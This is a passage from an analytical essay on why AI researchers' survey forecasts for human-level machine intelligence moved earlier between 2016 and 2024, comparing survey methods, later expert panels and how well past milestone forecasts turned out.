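The fall rules out some versions of the explanation that few respondents had thought hard about the question. If respondents always gave the same number of years, the date would have moved later. If only the 8% or so who had thought "a great deal" about the subject responded to news, the average couldn't have risen by more than about four points. It also seems less likely that people repeated a date they had read somewhere, because 2060 should have been more familiar than ever. The paper on the 2016 survey was the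 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and the 2022 survey had repeated nearly the same date. It remains possible that people without settled views ignore the subject until they can't avoid it, and then change their answers a lot.

Changes in who answered the surveys also now seem unimportant, though they could still have hidden a change of opinion between 2016 and 2022. The 2023 survey recorded a large shift even though it drew a new and much larger sample from a wider set of venues, so new respondents don't automatically hide such a change. For them to have hidden one between 2016 and 2022, the newcomers in those years would have had to be unusually sceptical, unlike those in 2023.

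### Too many things happened at once

OpenAI followed ChatGPT with GPT-4 in March 2023. Well-known researchers warned the public about AI, thousands of people signed open letters on its dangers, and governments began to discuss regulation. All of this happened between two consecutive surveys. Researchers who read about GPT-4 in a newspaper had often tried it themselves too, so their forecasts can't show which experience mattered.

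A few other answers give hints. The years between 2016 and 2022 had brought large changes in opinions about safety and almost none in the HLMI date. After 2022 it was the other way round:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% date for HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Society should prioritize safety research more or much more | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Russell's argument points at a very important problem, or one of the most important | 39% | 58% | 54% |
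| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI | 9% | 14% | 9% |

The answers about safety moved less than the date did. This is evidence against the public warnings as the main cause, since they should have changed the safety answers at least as much. But it isn't decisive, because someone can believe a famous researcher who says that human-level AI is near and still disagree that it is dangerous.

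General excitement about AI is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the forecast dates for automating truck drivers and surgeons moved earlier even though a chatbot provides little evidence about either job. Still, the dates that moved most were for tasks such as writing a novel, on which language models had visibly improved, as one would expect if respondents were following the evidence.

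AI Impacts also changed how it recruited people. It ran a pilot with two randomly chosen groups of 1,003 researchers and offered payment to only one. Based on the response rates, it decided to offer everyone $50, as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. Payment might have changed the forecasts by changing who replied, but there is no obvious reason it would make them earlier. People who answer for the money are probably less absorbed by AI timelines than people who answer for nothing, and people absorbed by the subject often expect HLMI soon. The fall in the average probability of an extremely bad outcome would be consistent with a sample containing fewer worried people. If that happened, the HLMI date would have dropped further without payment.

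The pilot offered payment to randomly chosen researchers, so it could have tested this, but the unpaid group was too small. At the survey's overall response rate, that group would have produced fewer than 90 HLMI forecasts, and a comparison between two groups of that size could easily miss a ten-year effect.

AI Impacts also mentions some changes to the order and flow of the questions. These could matter, because people give much later dates for full automation when they forecast jobs first. But the effect would have to be remarkably large to shorten the wait by 12 years under both framings.

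ChatGPT may also have mainly drawn attention to evidence that already existed. The Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI had already reached 2028 a month before ChatGPT came out, after the breakthroughs of spring 2022. Some of those results were public when researchers answered the 2022 survey, but researchers may have needed another year to take them in.

### The surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports that the survey's 50% date for HLMI was 2042, five years earlier than in 2023, and that its 50% date for full automation of labor was 2098, 18 years earlier.

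The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. They received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. (AI Impacts' website calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right if the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.) The lower response rate makes it more likely that the kind of people who reply has changed. Still, the result makes it less likely that the 2047 date was a brief overreaction to ChatGPT. The Metaculus date jumped to 2032 after GPT-3 and then drifted most of the way back, but two years after ChatGPT the researchers' date had moved even earlier.

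Concern had also started to rise again. Portfolio gives a median probability of 10% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI, up from 5% in 2023. The forecast date and the level of concern moved together this time, unlike in either of the previous intervals.

The answers were more than 18 months old when the results came out. Opinion in 2026 is available only from surveys with other definitions. The best of these is probably the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which answered in April and May 2026. To count as AGI in that survey, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do. The superforecasters'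 median date was 2047.

These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so they are earlier than the unconditional dates would be. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and half of that probability falls before 2050, then the chance by 2050 is about 40%, and the unconditional 50% date must be after 2050. The panel's experts therefore seem more cautious than AI Impacts' respondents had been sixteen months before, even though the panel's definition of AGI requires no physical skills. The high standard of performance and the need for the panel to agree may each explain some of this.

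The superforecasters' position has changed more than the experts'. In the 2022 tournament they were much more cautious than the experts. In 2026 their AGI date was slightly earlier than the experts', and they also gave an earlier date on a question about software. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. When the survey opened, the best result was an hour and a half.

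A smaller survey from October 2026 is relevant to the doubts about scaling. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, describes answers that the news site Cybernews collected from 103 researchers. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years.

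Yet 52.4% said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% were sure that current methods were enough. Two-thirds gave a date within five years, so at least 18% of the sample must have given such a date while also saying a breakthrough was needed. The percentages are rough because the sample had only 103 people, who may not resemble AI Impacts' respondents. But the answers show that a researcher can think today's methods are inadequate and still expect AGI very soon. Doubts about scaling lead to a distant forecast only when a researcher also expects the missing ideas to take a long time to find.

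### Whether the earlier forecasts were mistaken

Nobody can score a forecast of HLMI by 2060 yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the related point that experts, whatever they know about AI systems, have no track record of predicting AGI, which makes it hard to say how far to trust them. The task milestones are the nearest thing to a track record, and four of them have fairly clear criteria:

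| Milestone | 2016 survey's 50% date | 2022 survey's 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | After mid-2022 | Met in March 2020 |
| Writing simple Python programs from a specification and examples | Late 2024 | About 2027 | Met by 2024, perhaps by 2023 |
| Folding laundry as well as a shop employee | Early 2022 | After mid-2022 | Not met by October 2023 |
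| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | 2043 at the latest | Gold-level results in a related contest by July 2025 |

The Atari forecast was about five years too late. That error counts against the 2016 respondents, but we can learn little from it about the 2022 respondents, who could not give a date in the past.

The Python forecasts are the most revealing. In its 2025 review of expert forecasts, 80,000 Hours judged that AI could perhaps meet the survey's description of the Python task in 2023 and definitely could by 2024. The people surveyed in 2016 had been almost exactly right. Those surveyed in 2022 had six more years of evidence, including GPT-3, but gave a date about three years too late. Even in October 2023, when ChatGPT was already writing code, the combined forecast was 2025. Part of that delay is unavoidable, because no one can forecast a date earlier than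 the present, so the average will be later than the present if any respondents think the task isn't done yet, but this doesn't account for the five-year wait forecast in 2022.

The forecast for folding laundry, by contrast, was too early. When Grace and colleagues discussed the October 2023 results, they still listed folding laundry among the tasks that would imply substantial progress in robotics. Even if a robot has met the standard since, it did so well over a year after the 50% date.

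A single miss at 50% is no disgrace, of course. Half of all such forecasts should come true after their dates.

The forecast dates for mathematics look much too late. The Forecasting Research Institute, in scoring its 2022 tournament, recorded that AI had reached gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. The Olympiad is for school students and the Putnam is for undergraduates, so this doesn't strictly settle the Putnam milestone, but 2050 now seems very late for it. The forecasts for research mathematics may also be too late. VentureBeat reports that the 2023 respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for top journals and 27 to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Three years later, Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, reports that an international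 panel of experts counted mathematics among the fields that AI is already transforming and that people had believed to be beyond its reach.

Forecasters have kept making this kind of mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and by his account only slightly. Todd counts his own March 2025 forecasts among the underestimates, which makes his assessment easier to trust. However, it covers a short period in which AI advanced quickly. A similar comparison for self-driving cars in the late 2010s would probably have made the sceptics look more accurate.

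Later forecasts can help us judge whether the 2022 forecast was mistaken without waiting for HLMI. A good forecaster shouldn't expect to raise a probability later, because any rise they can foresee should already be in the forecast. The chance of HLMI by 2060 was 50% in the 2022 survey and about 66% in 2023. The December 2024 answers put the 50% date at 2042, and 2060 was then twice as far away, so the chance by 2060 would be about 75% if we again assume it is the same every year. Two rises in a row are consistent with researchers having responded too slowly in 2022, but an unbiased forecaster would also see them about one time in four, so they are only weak evidence of a mistake.

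In 2016, researchers expected machines to fold laundry decades before they could compete in the Putnam, but the order has turned out to be nearly the reverse. Learning that mathematics was easier than expected and housework harder should change researchers' views about which tasks will delay HLMI, but it isn't clear that they should expect it any sooner.
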